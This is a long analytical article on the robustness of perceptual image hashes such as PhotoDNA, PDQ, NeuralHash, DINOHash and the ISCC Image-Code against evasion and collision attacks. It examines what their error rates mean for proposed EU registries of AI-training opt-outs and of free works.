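Both verdicts can be right about the situation they describe. Forcing a match with a clean-looking picture is difficult for an attacker limited to a few thousand queries to a hidden PDQ system. The same attacker can still evade a match at a strict threshold, and unlimited computation makes both attacks much easier.

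### What secrecy protected

Companies have often tried to limit attackers by keeping the algorithm secret. Jain and colleagues report that Dolhansky and Canton Ferrer recommended this after studying collisions. Microsoft and the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which now owns PhotoDNA, gave the software only to organisations that signed a confidentiality agreement.

That secrecy lasted about eleven years. In 2020, someone extracted a working copy of PhotoDNA from forensic software, and it later appeared on GitHub. Prokos and colleagues ran their attacks on this copy, whose behavior other researchers had found to be consistent with published descriptions of PhotoDNA.

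Before the leak, secrecy gave some protection. Prokos and colleagues also trained neural networks to imitate PhotoDNA and PDQ, then used the imitations to build forced matches, but none of these worked against the real hash functions. An attacker who can't compute an image's real hash has no reliable way to make the image match a chosen one. Evasion requires less precision, which may be why *Bugs in our Pockets* describes changes that carry over from one hash function to another.

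Secrecy also kept independent researchers from finding faults. Deryck and colleagues gave the first mathematical description of a function that produces the same codes as PhotoDNA on a large set of test pictures. They found that the code depends only on the sum of each pixel's red, green and blue values, so pictures in quite different colours can share a code. They also found that the function is differentiable, so an attacker can calculate directly how a small change to the picture affects the code. Prokos and colleagues had assumed it was not differentiable and estimated those effects by trial. PhotoDNA had been in use since 2009, but the companies relying on it had no public analysis of these weaknesses.

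Apple had less chance of keeping NeuralHash secret because the software was designed to run on customers' devices. Researchers produced collisions soon after Apple announced it in August 2021. Struppek and colleagues extracted the network and the data for its final step from a Mac. Jain and colleagues cite Apple's comment that the availability of the code was "expected behavior". Apple has since updated NeuralHash and kept the new version's details confidential, according to Madden and colleagues, who tested it as a black box.

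Hiding only part of such a system may not help. Dolhansky and Canton Ferrer explain that if an attacker makes the neural network produce the same output for two pictures, any later step that turns that output into a code will give both the same code.

Neither leak exposed the databases. An attacker who doesn't know which codes a system is looking for has no target for a forced match, though Struppek and colleagues note that someone with copies of the pictures could compute the codes. Companies that scan pictures on their own servers also have people check each alleged match, which limits the harm from a collision even when the algorithm is public.

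### An open standard has no secrets to keep

An opt-out registry can't rely on a secret algorithm, because everyone who uses it must be able to compute the same codes. An attacker can also download the ISCC's open-source software, read how it works and run it privately as often as necessary, so nobody can limit the number of runs or notice a suspicious pattern.

Anyone with a copy of the harbour picture can also compute its fingerprint, even if the registry never publishes its records. An AI developer could keep its match threshold private, but Jain and colleagues argue that attackers can estimate a reasonable threshold from the typical distances between pictures. Their attack worked even at thresholds well above those a real system would choose.

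Openness also helps registries, because researchers can examine an open algorithm without waiting for a leak, and a registry can learn about weaknesses before it depends on the codes. But this helps only if someone tests the algorithm, and the attack studies by Jain, Struppek, Prokos, Madden, Sun and their colleagues did not include the ISCC.

The success rates of the published attacks can't be transferred directly to the Image-Code. Tests of pHash are a good guide to how the Image-Code responds to ordinary edits, but an attacker's success also depends on the code's length, how the picture is prepared and the matching threshold. A registry that relies on the Image-Code would need separate tests of evasion and forced matches, at the threshold it uses and against an attacker who can compute unlimited codes.

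## Fingerprints designed to resist attack

Developers have tried three ways of protecting fingerprints against evasion and collision attacks. They train a neural network on attacked pictures, prove that no small change can undo a match, or keep an existing hash but change the pictures and the comparison method. All three have difficulty preventing evasion without causing false matches. The easiest way to make a fingerprint impossible to evade is to give every picture the same code, but then any picture would match everything in the registry.

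### Training on attacked pictures

In adversarial training, developers attack their own network while they train it and adjust it until an attacked picture gets the same code as the clean one. *Provenance Detection for AI-Generated Images* (Singhi, Yadav and colleagues, 2025) uses this method to build DINOHash. DINOHash starts from DINOv2, a network that learned from unlabelled pictures to describe a picture in nearly the same way after a crop or a colour change. DINOv2 turns a picture into 768 numbers. DINOHash reduces these to 96 uncorrelated numbers, then turns each into a 1 if it is positive and a 0 if not.

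During training, the software searched for the change that disturbed the code most, moving each colour value by at most 8 of the 255 steps between black and white. It then adjusted the network to resist that change. The first attempt failed because the network was trained only to make the codes of attacked and clean pictures match, and it learned to give every picture the same code. Singhi and colleagues fixed this by comparing the attacked picture's code with the one the original network had given the clean picture.

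DINOHash was tested on a million AI-generated pictures. Each edited copy was cropped by 20% on every side, leaving 36% of the area, then put through JPEG compression at quality 30 and a filter such as blurring. DINOHash beat its rivals by 12% on average in bit accuracy, the share of bits that stay the same, for which 50% is chance. The rivals were NeuralHash, Stable Signature (a watermark that the image generator itself adds) and an older watermark. The comparison did not include PDQ or the ISCC.

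DINOHash also recognised more copies than NeuralHash or Stable Signature at the same false match rate. However, Singhi and colleagues calculated that rate instead of measuring it, assuming that unrelated codes behave like coin tosses. Like DINOHash, NeuralHash has 96 bits, and Roboflow's two accidental matches showed that such a calculation can be far from the true rate.

The results under attack are harder to interpret because Singhi and colleagues label them only as "performance". With white-box access and changes of up to 4 steps, DINOHash scored 62.0%, compared with 0.1% for NeuralHash and 0% for Stable Signature. With changes of up to 8 steps, DINOHash scored 64.8%. If these figures are bit accuracy, the attack changed about 36 of the 96 bits, far more than a registry could tolerate. If they are the share of pictures that still matched, more than a third no longer did. The rise from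 62.0% to 64.8% is also suspicious, because an attacker allowed to change a value by 8 steps can still change it by 4. The attack probably missed some changes that would have worked.

Sun and colleagues later used white-box access to evade DINOHash on every picture. Their weakest attack changed a typical colour value by about 11 steps, more than the 8 that DINOHash was trained against. Adversarial training evidently gives some protection against changes up to the size it covers, but cannot be relied on against larger ones.

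Training a fingerprint to resist attack doesn't have to make it less accurate on ordinary copies. Singhi and colleagues describe their adversarial training scheme as the first for perceptual hashing, but *ARIA* (2022) had already applied adversarial training to fingerprints that trace pictures to their source. That system found 91.6% of manipulated pictures without an attack and 85.1% with one, while earlier work found 80.1% without an attack and none with one. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result for CLIP, a network trained on pictures and captions. The version trained against attacks was also better than existing measures at judging how alike two pictures look.

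### What a certificate proves

CertPHash, by Yang and colleagues, was the first perceptual hash with a certificate, a guarantee that covers every change up to a stated size, including changes made by attacks nobody has invented yet. A failed attack shows only that the hash resisted that attack.

A toy network shows how the method works. It takes one number, multiplies it by 2, replaces a negative result with zero, and then multiplies by 3 and by 4. If an attacker can set the input anywhere between −1 and 2, the value lies between −2 and 4 after the first multiplication, then between 0 and 4, then 0 and 12, and finally 0 and 48. These ranges prove that the output can't exceed 48, so there is no need to test individual inputs. For a real hash, the software starts with a limit on how much the attacker can change the input and calculates the resulting range for every number in the code. If even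 the most distant code in those ranges is within the match threshold, no change within that limit can evade the match.

The ranges grow with every layer, so for most networks they end up too wide to prove anything. Yang and colleagues trained one network with ordinary adversarial training and could certify only 0.01% of its pictures against changes of 8 steps. CertPHash's training therefore rewards narrow ranges and penalises the network when the codes of unrelated pictures could be too close.

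For a network that imitates PhotoDNA, they certified every test photograph against evasion by changes of up to 8 steps per colour value. The photographs were only 64 × 64 pixels. They counted two codes as a match if the differences between their 144 values added up to 1,800 or less. This threshold is looser than the Euclidean distance of 150 that Steinebach recommends, because it accepts every pair within that distance and some pairs further apart.

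The certificate against collisions is much narrower. The software works backwards from a code to a region that contains every picture able to produce a similar code, and checks whether the regions of two test pictures overlap. This takes too much computation for the networks that handle photographs. Yang and colleagues could do it only for handwritten digits, with a small network that imitates PDQ, and 95.4% of the digits passed. The certificate covers only collisions among the test digits, so an attacker could still start from another picture. When they attacked photographs, with typical changes of about 25 steps, they forced a match for 19% of the pictures with CertPHash, compared with 90% with an ordinary network.

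### What the guarantee costs

The guarantee does not reduce accuracy by the measure that Yang and colleagues chose, which estimates how often an edited copy scores closer to its original than an unrelated picture does. Averaged over 16 kinds of edit, the figure was 98% for CertPHash, 93% for PhotoDNA, 92% for PDQ and 84% for NeuralHash. Training took about five times as long as for an ordinary network, roughly six hours instead of one on a single graphics processor, but computing a hash takes no longer than usual.

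But this measure averages over all unrelated pairs, while a large registry's false matches come from the rare pairs that are unusually close. In *RD-PHash*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues measured how fully a hash uses its bits by calculating the entropy of each bit, which is 1 if the bit is set for half of all pictures and 0 if it never changes. Ordinary PDQ scored 1.00. The versions of CertPHash that imitate PDQ scored 0.50 and 0.43, with the lower score for the version trained against larger changes.

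An average entropy of 0.50 means that two unrelated pictures differ in only about 50 to 64 of the 256 bits, depending on how the loss is spread over the code. Yang and colleagues set the match threshold for PDQ at 90 bits, so a typical unrelated pair would match. That fits the collision test by Sun and colleagues, in which the certified version of PDQ matched every unrelated pair at a threshold of 20% of the bits. The certified version of PhotoDNA matched 5.9% of the pairs. At that rate, each lookup in a registry of 6.6 million records would return about 390,000 false matches.

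Jiang and colleagues were promoting a competing method, and Sun worked on both papers, so the two findings are not independent. Still, anyone with the published models could repeat the simple count behind the entropy figures.

### Why crops and rotations fall outside

CertPHash's certificate assumes that the attacker changes the brightness of pixels without moving the picture's contents, but cropping moves them. If the edge of the quay shifts by one pixel, a pixel that showed bright water now shows dark stone, and its value may change by 150 steps instead of 8. A viewer would not notice the shift, but it is a very large change by the certificate's measure.

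Yang and colleagues therefore tested crops and rotations without certifying them. CertPHash scored above 99% on their measure when at least three quarters of each side remained, but 84% when only half did. They acknowledge that no fixed list of edits can represent everything that happens to pictures in practice. The guarantee protects the photographer if someone adds invisible noise to the harbour picture, but not if someone tilts it slightly in a photo editor.

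### Protecting a hash without retraining it

DualShield, which Sun and colleagues introduced in August 2026, changes the picture instead of the hash. The software alters each colour value in the photographer's picture by up to 16 steps. It chooses the alteration over 200 rounds so that edited copies will match the picture more closely and unrelated pictures will still not match. She then publishes and registers only the altered version. When someone submits a copy, the registry adds random noise to the copy and to the registered picture and compares their codes. It does this 100 times and takes the majority result.

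Tests of the method covered eight learned hashes, with 300 pairs of pictures for each hash at each attack strength. The table gives the average share of attacks that succeeded.

| Attacker's access | Unprotected hash | Noisy comparisons only | Noisy comparisons and altered pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | 98.6% | 43.8% | 11.8% |
| Black-box | 20.6% | 18.0% | 1.3% |

The 11.8% combines three strengths of attack. The weakest almost never succeeded, the middle one succeeded in 4.6% of cases and the strongest in 30.8%. The SimDINO hash failed 98% of the time against the strongest attack, although that attack also ruins the picture. The black-box attacker could make only 1,500 queries per picture. An open registry can't enforce such a limit, so the white-box row is the relevant one.

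DualShield also issues certificates, for which it makes another 5,000 noisy comparisons. If nearly all of them match, a tiny further change to the copy can't reverse the majority, because the noisy versions of the two pictures are almost the same set. The size of change that the certificate covers is

*R* = *σ* · Φ⁻¹(*p*)

where *σ* is the strength of the noise, *p* is a cautious estimate of the share of noisy comparisons that match, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution. With *σ* at 0.10 and all 5,000 comparisons in agreement, *p* is 0.9986 and *R* is 0.2993. Sun and colleagues report exactly this average for seven of the eight hashes, so it is the most their set-up could certify. Using a million comparisons would raise it only to about 0.435. More noise would raise it faster but would blur the differences that the hash relies on.

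*R* measures the total change across all 786,432 colour values of a 512 × 512 picture. The table converts *R* and the other sizes of change into brightness steps per colour value.

| Change | Size in steps out of 255 |
|---|---|
| DualShield's certificate | 0.09 typical |
| Rounding to whole steps when a program saves a picture | 0.29 typical |
| CertPHash's certificate | 8 at most |
| DualShield's alteration before publication | 16 at most |
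| The three attacks on DualShield | 11, 26 and 52 typical |

The certificate covers only changes smaller than the rounding when the travel blog saves its copy, so the practical evidence for DualShield is the attack results. DualShield's own developers reported those results, and they leave stronger adaptive attacks to future work. Defences against such attacks often look better in their first tests than in later ones. Singhi and colleagues first tried a defence called DISCO and found that a standard attack broke it easily, despite published claims that it was robust.

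DualShield can also damage the picture. On a scale where 1 means identical, the altered pictures averaged 0.99 with the certified version of PDQ, but 0.70 with DINOHash and 0.63 with ViT2Hash. The weakest attacks on unprotected pictures scored 0.62, so with some hashes the protection changes a picture about as much as an attack does. Photographers may not accept that much change in their published work.

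Another drawback is that some hashes recognise fewer ordinary copies. SSCD's main advantage was that it could find cropped pictures, and it missed 2% of copies after a crop that kept 90% of each side. With DualShield, it missed 79%. After a slight rotation, the share it missed rose from 1% to 69% with DualShield.

Because the noise is added to the pictures, the registry must keep the registered pictures as well as their codes, and today's ISCC registries keep only codes. Sun and colleagues also tested pairs of pictures, whereas a registry first has to find the right record among millions. If an attacker has moved a copy's ordinary code far enough away, the search won't return the harbour picture and the noisy comparison won't happen. Looking up many noisy versions of every submitted picture would help, but each version needs its own hash and search. DualShield can't protect pictures that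 are already online, because the attacker can start from the unaltered version.

### Why 2,000 pairs are too few

Sun and colleagues compared 2,000 pairs of unrelated pictures for each hash to check that DualShield did not make the hashes match everything. NeuralHash, DINOHash, SSCD and SimDINO produced no false matches, with or without the defence. HybridHash produced one false match without the defence and six with it, which is too few to show whether the defence caused the increase.

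The test can detect a hash that has collapsed, as the certified version of PDQ had, but it can't show that a hash is accurate enough for a registry. By the rule of thumb for error-free tests, a hash that makes no errors in 2,000 comparisons could still have a true error rate of up to 0.15%, or about 9,900 false matches per lookup against 6.6 million records. Even this limit is optimistic, because the 2,000 pairs all came from the same 100 pictures, each used in about 40 pairs. The results are therefore not independent, and so few pictures are unlikely to include the near-twins that cause most accidental matches.

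The 20% threshold in these tests is also too loose for a registry. It lets two 96-bit codes match when they differ in up to 19 bits. Even if DINOHash codes were perfectly random, a billion lookups against 6.6 million records would produce about 6 million false matches. A stricter threshold would make all eight hashes easier to evade than the tests suggest.

A large enough test of the hashes themselves is not hard to run. To support a claimed rate of one false match per 1,000 lookups, a researcher would need about 20 billion comparisons without an error. Comparing every pair among 200,000 pictures would provide that many.

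### What a standard could adopt

An opt-out registry needs a fingerprinting method that anyone can run, always gives the same result for the same input, takes little computing power, and will still work in ten or twenty years.

The learned hashes are open enough for others to use. Singhi, Gupta and Struppek (2025), in *DINOHash*, released the model for several common programming tools, and Yang and colleagues published their code and trained models. But openness undoes part of DINOHash's defence. Singhi and colleagues argue that encrypting the registered codes makes collisions impossible, but anyone with the harbour picture can compute its code with the released model. Searching encrypted records is also slow. An ordinary computer took over 100 seconds to search 1,000 records, and at that rate a search of 6.6 million would take more than a week.

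CertPHash takes little compute to run, since its network has about 3 million parameters, compared with about 2 million for NeuralHash. DINOHash uses a much larger network, but a graphics processor can still run it in milliseconds. Different processors may round the arithmetic in both methods differently, so a value very close to a cut-off can produce a different code on another machine. A match threshold can tolerate a difference of a bit or two. DualShield's randomness is a bigger problem, because two developers could check the same doubtful copy and get opposite answers, and an auditor could not repeat either check exactly. Fixing the random numbers in advance would solve that, but Sun and colleagues assume that the attacker can't predict them.

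Greater tolerance also doesn't suit every purpose. Steinebach and Yannikos (2025), in *Robust Hashing Meets Inpainting*, tested hashes including PhotoDNA and the ISCC on pictures that AI tools had partly repainted, and found that the hashes could miss significant changes of meaning. If someone adds a warship to a photo of a harbour, the photographer's refusal to allow AI training should still apply to the altered copy, but a record of the photo's origin should not be treated as evidence that the ship is real.

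Stability is the hardest requirement for a learned hash to meet. Codes from two different networks can't be compared, even if both have 96 bits. The DINOHash of the March 2025 paper produced 96 bits from the base-size version of DINOv2. The project's download page, Proteus Photos' *DINOHash*, now lists a 512-bit hash from that network and a 96-bit hash from a smaller one as its recommended models, and also lists newer networks to build on. Such changes are normal for a research project, but a registry that had stored the original codes would have to keep running the original model or recompute its codes with a new one.

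The same conflict affects hashes that need no training. Jiang and colleagues found that in pHash and PDQ, a few coefficients are very large and most are small, so most bits depend on values close to the median and are easy to flip. Their method mixes all the coefficients in fixed proportions before comparing the results with the median, so that each result gets, on average, an equal share of the total. Under the same attacks, up to 71% fewer bits flipped than with earlier methods, and ordinary copies matched at least as well. The change takes fewer than ten lines of code and runs the same way every time. It doesn't rely on a secret, since the white-box attacker in their tests knew the proportions. They tested attacks on only 400 pictures and did not try to make different pictures match.

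This is probably the easiest defence for the ISCC to adopt, because its Image-Code is so similar to pHash. Adopting it would still make every existing code obsolete, and registries would need the original pictures again to compute new ones.

A registry could avoid this by keeping a small copy of each picture. At 224 × 224 pixels, DINOHash's input size, 6.6 million uncompressed pictures would need about one terabyte. The registry could then recompute every code whenever a better hash appeared, if photographers agreed to hand over copies.

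The alternative is to store codes from both an old and a new hash, label each with its version, and search for both. An evader would then have to defeat both hashes at once. However, the two hashes' false matches would add up, and pictures registered before the change would have only the old code, with its known weaknesses. PhotoDNA has had the same problem since its software leaked. Companies can't easily replace it because their databases are full of its codes, and attackers can keep studying the algorithm for as long as those databases are in use.

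## What the errors mean for opt-out registries

In July 2026, the European Commission published a study that backs an EU registry of AI training refusals, with the ISCC as its fingerprint. If the EU builds this registry, the Image-Code's error rates will largely determine which copies of the harbour picture developers recognise. Who each error harms depends on factors such as what the registry records, who runs the check and what that person stands to gain.

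### The registry that the Commission studied

In its contract notice *Study to assess the feasibility of a central registry* (2025), the European Commission requested a study of whether a registry could let owners refuse the use of individual works and let AI developers find those refusals. Capgemini's Spanish subsidiary and Visionary Analytics won the contract. Pinsent Masons reports that the consultants combined desk research with interviews, a survey and a workshop. They concluded that today's opt-outs often don't work well in practice, and that developers who rely on them meet contradictory signals.

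In the proposed registry that Wolters Kluwer describes, an owner computes the ISCC of a work, creates a record and marks the work as opted out. A developer who obtains a piece of content computes its ISCC and checks it against the registry. Software can automate every step. A picture agency could import its records in bulk, while the harbour photographer would fill in a form. She wouldn't have to give the registry a copy of her picture, because the ISCC project's software can compute the code in her web browser. But the registry would then have no pictures from which to compute better codes later.

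Owners could also list whole websites for developers to exclude before crawling. This works much like robots.txt and needs no fingerprint. Established identifiers, such as the ISBN for books and the ISRC for recordings, would remain authoritative, and the ISCC would cover works that have none.

In the last step, the developer checks the code against the registry, which requires a match threshold. Wolters Kluwer compares this step to a sieve that answers true or false, but concedes that this is a gross oversimplification because developers will probably need fuller answers. Neither Wolters Kluwer nor Pinsent Masons gives a threshold or an error rate from the study. Pinsent Masons does quote the study's description of the fingerprint as stable across "file-name changes, format conversions and near-identical copies". Tests on pictures support this for renamed and converted files, but they support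 it for near-identical copies only if that term excludes pictures cropped by 5% on each side.

The consultants also examined procedures for redress and disputes, but the registry would not rule on ownership. If the travel blog's owner and the photographer both claimed the harbour picture, someone else would have to decide who owned it. Keller and Posth add that the study did not determine how to govern the system.

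According to Preiss (2026), in *EU study backs copyright registry pilot for AI training opt-outs*, the consultants want the EU to run a pilot before any wider rollout. The pilot would test a central search tool linked to industry or national bodies that handle registrations. OPI, Greece's copyright organisation, says only that the Commission will consider possible next steps (*New study on the establishment of an EU-level text and data mining*). STM, an association of academic publishers, objects that the registry would be expensive to build and maintain (*EU Commission publishes feasibility study on TDM right reservation registry*).

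A pilot could measure false matches without collecting new data, because CommonsDB already holds over 6.6 million ISCC records. If all of these were pictures, comparing every pair would take about 22 trillion comparisons, or about six hours on one processor core at a billion comparisons a second. Codes as random as the Image-Code's design allows would produce about 27,000 pairs within 8 bits of each other. A much larger number would mean either that CommonsDB holds many versions of the same pictures or that different pictures get similar codes, and people could inspect a sample to find out which. Roboflow found NeuralHash's two accidental collisions in a similar way. Measuring missed matches takes more work, because somebody has to find real copies of registered pictures on the web and count how many the code matches.

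### Copies beyond the owner's control

Wolters Kluwer sees the main advantage of fingerprints as reaching content that owners no longer control. Suppose 20 other websites hold copies of the harbour picture, 17 only shrunk and 3 cropped. The photographer's robots.txt protects none of these copies. An ISCC lookup would find nearly all of the 17 and probably miss the 3. That is a large improvement, but a developer who crawled all 20 sites would still train on her picture through the copies the lookup missed.

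An owner's opt-out succeeds completely only if the lookup recognises every copy of the picture. If it misses each copy with probability *m*, and the misses are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* copies gets through is 1 − (1 − *m*)^*n*. Even with a 2% miss rate, the highest that the US child protection center concedes for PhotoDNA, that chance is 33% for 20 copies and 87% for 100. The owners of the most widely copied pictures, who most need a registry, are therefore the least likely to keep their work out entirely. Removing most of the copies still helps them, because a model is more likely to reproduce a picture that occurs many times in its training data.

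A change of mind takes effect only when a developer next checks the registry, although Wolters Kluwer writes that an edited record reaches every copy instantaneously. If a company collects its pictures in March, a rights holder refuses in May and training starts in June, the refusal counts only if the company checks the registry again before training. The refusal does not change models already trained on the picture. A registry therefore needs a rule on how recent a check must be.

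The British government considered a "do not train" registry in its December 2024 consultation on AI and copyright. According to Pinsent Masons, respondents objected that opting out would heavily burden individuals and small firms, and that opting out every copy on every platform would be impossible. The government shelved the proposal and decided to gather more evidence. A fingerprint registry meets part of this objection, since one record covers the shrunken copies on every platform. Rights holders still have to register their work, and the tests on crops suggest that photographers should also register each cropped version they have published themselves.

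### Bitkom's case against the ISCC

The sharpest criticism of fingerprint registries comes from the German digital industry association Bitkom, whose members include almost all global technology companies. Its *TDM opt-out solutions* (2026), a response to a Commission consultation, reviews seven ways of refusing AI training and recommends none of them. One is TDM·AI, a protocol from Sebastian Posth's company Liccium that attaches a signed refusal to a work's ISCC. Bitkom calls the ISCC outdated and prone to collisions, and argues that even modest error rates would produce massive numbers of mistakes across the whole web. It also objects that nobody has properly defined the thresholds and that matching would take too much computing power. Bitkom gives no measurements to support these claims.

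Whether the ISCC is too prone to collisions depends on the threshold and the size of the registry. The table shows the share of unrelated pictures a developer would wrongly exclude by dropping every match. It assumes 64-bit codes that are as random as the Image-Code's design allows, and the share would be somewhat higher for real photographs.

| Match threshold | 6.6 million records | 1 billion records |
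|---|---|---|
| 4 bits | 0.0002% | 0.03% |
| 6 bits | 0.02% | 2.4% |
| 8 bits | 0.8% | 72% |
| 10 bits | 23% | Nearly 100% |

For a registry the size of CommonsDB with a threshold of 8 bits, the massive number of mistakes Bitkom refers to would be about 8 million wrongly matched pictures out of a billion. A developer could do without those. But large picture agencies hold hundreds of millions of pictures each, so an opt-out registry that attracted them could reach a billion records, and at that size the same threshold would wrongly exclude most pictures on the web. The registry would have to tighten the threshold to about 4 bits. Judging by the tests of pHash, it would still recognise nearly all copies that websites had only shrunk or recompressed, but would miss most of those with an added logo or a 5% crop. Codes of 256 bits would ease the problem if the extra bits carry new information.

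Bitkom is right about thresholds. Pan's drafts of the standard don't set a threshold, so two developers who chose thresholds of 4 and 10 bits would reach different verdicts on the same copies, yet both could claim to respect the registry.

The objection about computing power is weak for codes this short. At the same billion comparisons a second per core, a server with 64 processor cores could compare a billion pictures with 6.6 million records in a little over a day. Comparing them with a billion records would take about six months, but a well-known shortcut avoids most of the comparisons. If the threshold is 4 bits, the software cuts every code into five pieces. Four differences can affect at most four pieces, so two matching codes must share at least one. The software then examines only the records that share a piece, fewer than one in a thousand. A threshold of 8 requires nine shorter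 pieces, and about one record in 15 shares at least one of them. A strict threshold therefore makes the search faster as well as more accurate.

Bitkom also criticises the Do Not Train registry of the company Spawning, where owners opt out web addresses or individual images. The association reports downtime and points out that checking every item with a central service slows developers down. DECORAIT, a prototype that Balan, Black and colleagues presented in 2023, spreads the records across a shared ledger and uses visual fingerprints to look up the training consent recorded for a picture. A simpler remedy is to let developers download the list. A billion 64-bit codes take up 8 GB, so a company could keep a copy on its own computers and fetch the changes every day, and an outage would only delay an update.

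### Who pays for each error

The same two errors hurt different people depending on what the registry records.

| Registry | Missed match | False match |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals of AI training | A developer trains on a work whose owner refused | A developer leaves out an unrelated work |
| Free works | A user can't confirm that a free work is free | A user treats a protected work as free |

In an opt-out registry, a missed match lets a developer train on a picture whose owner opted out, which defeats the registry's purpose. A false match does fairly little harm. The developer loses one picture among a billion. The owner of the wrongly matched picture loses a place in the training set, which matters to someone who wants their work used in AI training, such as a museum that has released its collection. Pictures with plain backgrounds or common layouts will be wrongly excluded more often than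 others because they are more likely to match by accident.

This difference makes much human review of matches unnecessary. A developer who drops every doubtful picture doesn't have to identify the wrong matches, as long as the threshold keeps them to a small share. Bitkom complains that matching will produce both false positives and false negatives, but this treats the two errors as equally harmful, which they are not.

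The photographer and the museum are both unlikely to notice these errors. YouTube notifies an uploader of each claim and lets them dispute it. But most AI companies don't publish a list of the pictures they trained on, so the photographer can't see that a cropped copy got through, and the museum can't see that its picture was left out. The study's dispute procedures could resolve a disagreement over a record that both sides can read, but they would rarely deal with an error made inside a company's own software.

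Who is legally responsible for a missed match is also unclear. If courts accept a registry record as a valid reservation under Article 4, the reservation would arguably cover the cropped copy too, so a developer who ran the check correctly would still have copied the picture without permission. The EU could instead decide that a correct check is enough, leaving the photographer to bear the loss. The choice would also affect where developers set the matching threshold, since they have a reason to match loosely if they remain liable for missed copies, and as strictly as the rules allow if a check protects them from liability.

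### When the registry lists free works

These errors have the opposite consequences in CommonsDB, a registry of free works. By August 2026, museums, libraries and rightsholders had declared almost 6.5 million works in it, against a target of five million, according to Open Future's *CommonsDB Final Conference* (2026). Open Future, which led the project, considers deciding who should run the registry harder than building it.

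Open Future's *CommonsDB Feasibility Study (Part 1)* (2025) explains that the registry's partners set out to give users more legal certainty, but a false match can make a user wrongly confident that a picture is free. Suppose a company wants to collect only free pictures and looks up a billion from the web, one in 1,000 of which is in the registry. With 64-bit codes and a threshold of 8, it would find the million registered pictures but also match about 8 million others. Nearly nine in ten pictures in its collection would be false matches, and many of those would be protected. A threshold of 4 would produce fewer than 2,000 false matches.

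A strict threshold does little harm in a registry of free works, because a user who gets no match is only as uncertain as before. Such a registry should therefore match strictly, while an opt-out registry should match as loosely as its size permits, even if both store the same codes. CommonsDB's users also need more protection from errors than YouTube's do. McCarthy (2026), in *Reflecting on the CommonsDB Final Conference*, describes automated systems making split-second copyright decisions about billions of works, which leaves no time for a person to compare two pictures.

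This affects how Europe connects its registries. Keller and Posth expect many of them, run by organisations that know the works. They propose that the registries share their records over a common protocol so that anyone can search them together. They want the EU Intellectual Property Office to certify the registries and run the system that combines them. But a combined search with one threshold would suit either the refusals or the free works, not both. It would also return contradictory answers whenever a picture matched a refusal in one registry and a free licence in another. The search tool could avoid this by reporting the kind of claim and the distance for each match, so that developers can apply the appropriate rule.

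### False claims that need no false match

Anyone who has the harbour picture can register a false claim under its real fingerprint, without a collision attack. Bitkom raises this problem with three systems. It says Spawning's registry has no robust check of identity or ownership. TDM·AI and Valunode's Open Rights Data Exchange ask for signed credentials, which may identify who made a claim but don't prove that this person owns the work. The evidence supports Bitkom here, and better fingerprinting wouldn't fix this. The date of a claim doesn't prove ownership either, because the harbour picture had been online for years before any registry existed, and the travel blog's owner could register it first.

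People could register false refusals for several reasons. A company might want to keep a rival's pictures out of the AI systems that customers ask for recommendations. Someone who opposes AI training might register works that belong to other people, or to nobody. When two claims conflict, developers would probably honour the refusal because leaving the picture out is safer. A false refusal would therefore stand until the real owner discovered it.

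Licence fees would make the problem worse by rewarding people like the copyright trolls whom Bechtold and colleagues blamed for wrong claims on YouTube. The registry in the Commission's study would not include a licensing marketplace, but Wolters Kluwer suggests that the registry's records could support one later.

A false declaration that a protected work is free does more damage than a false refusal, because people who trust it may publish the work. CommonsDB's signatures reduce this risk by making false declarations traceable. Keller and Posth also want registries to stay close to organisations that can verify claims and answer for their records, and the pilot in the Commission's study would link its search tool to such organisations. This suits photographers who belong to an agency or a collecting society, but others have nobody to vouch for them, and Wolters Kluwer reports that registration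 should be open to every rightsholder. A registry might accept unverified refusals from anyone but require proof for declarations that a work is free, since a wrong refusal is much easier to correct.

### Who would try to evade the check

Most research on evasion concerns upload scanning, where a company checks pictures against a database and the sender has a reason to alter them. With an opt-out registry, the developer both holds the picture and checks its fingerprint. A developer who wants to train on refused works can skip the check, so the high success rates of white-box evasion attacks are of little use in judging this kind of cheating.

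A developer could also ignore refusals less openly by accepting only identical codes, while truthfully reporting that it had searched the registry for every picture. Judging by McKeown and Buchanan's test of pHash, exact matching would miss about one harshly recompressed copy in six, and most copies that had been cropped or had a logo added. An outsider couldn't tell this practice from honest use of a weak fingerprint. The registry would have to set the matching threshold, and an auditor could give the developer's system a set of edited copies and count how many it recognised.

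Others may still have a reason to evade matches, such as a company that sells scraped pictures to developers who do check the registry, since it earns more if fewer of its pictures match. It could crop them slightly or run one of the published attacks. The travel blog's owner gains nothing from evading a match.

STM argues that a registry doesn't settle whether AI companies will comply. Creative Commons' *Key Issues* (2026), a submission to a Commission consultation, complains that existing tools such as robots.txt are not respected and proposes an EU opt-out registry. A company that ignores robots.txt is unlikely to obey a registry, but if the registry is public, the company can no longer claim that nobody could have found the refusal. The legal duty also needs to be clearer. ISO has standardised the ISCC as an identifier, but that doesn't make a registry lookup one of the protocols that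 signatories of the AI Act's code of practice promised to follow.

### What robots.txt does better

In a post, the Disruptive Competition Project, run by the technology trade group Computer & Communications Industry Association, considers only robots.txt mature enough and rejects the seven other methods the European Commission had explored. It wants the EU to support the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets many internet standards, in extending robots.txt with a shared vocabulary for refusals. In October 2026, four AI companies backed a shared robots.txt signal.

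A signal of this kind spares crawlers a download. It also doesn't depend on a threshold, so no unrelated picture can match it by accident. If all developers read the signal the same way, website owners no longer have to write separate rules for each company's crawler, and regulators can check compliance from a website's visitor logs.

But the CCIA's criticisms of other methods are mainly aimed at metadata and count less against a registry, which avoids both stripped and outdated notices. The post's complaint that metadata doesn't show who owns the copyright does apply to a registry. It also applies to robots.txt, since the person who controls a website decides for every picture on it, including pictures that belong to others. The travel blog gives a permission that only the photographer could give when it lets crawlers in, and a site that blocks them refuses on behalf of every contributor,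 whatever they want.

The CCIA is right that fingerprint lookups for AI training are far less proven than robots.txt. That is a good reason to keep robots.txt as the first check and use fingerprints for what remains. The Commission's study combines a list of sites to skip before crawling with an ISCC lookup for content that developers have already collected. If developers adopted only the shared signal, the photographer's own website would be better protected than before, but the travel blog's robots.txt would still let the crawler in. Only a lookup could connect the copy found there to her refusal.

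## What the errors mean for provenance records

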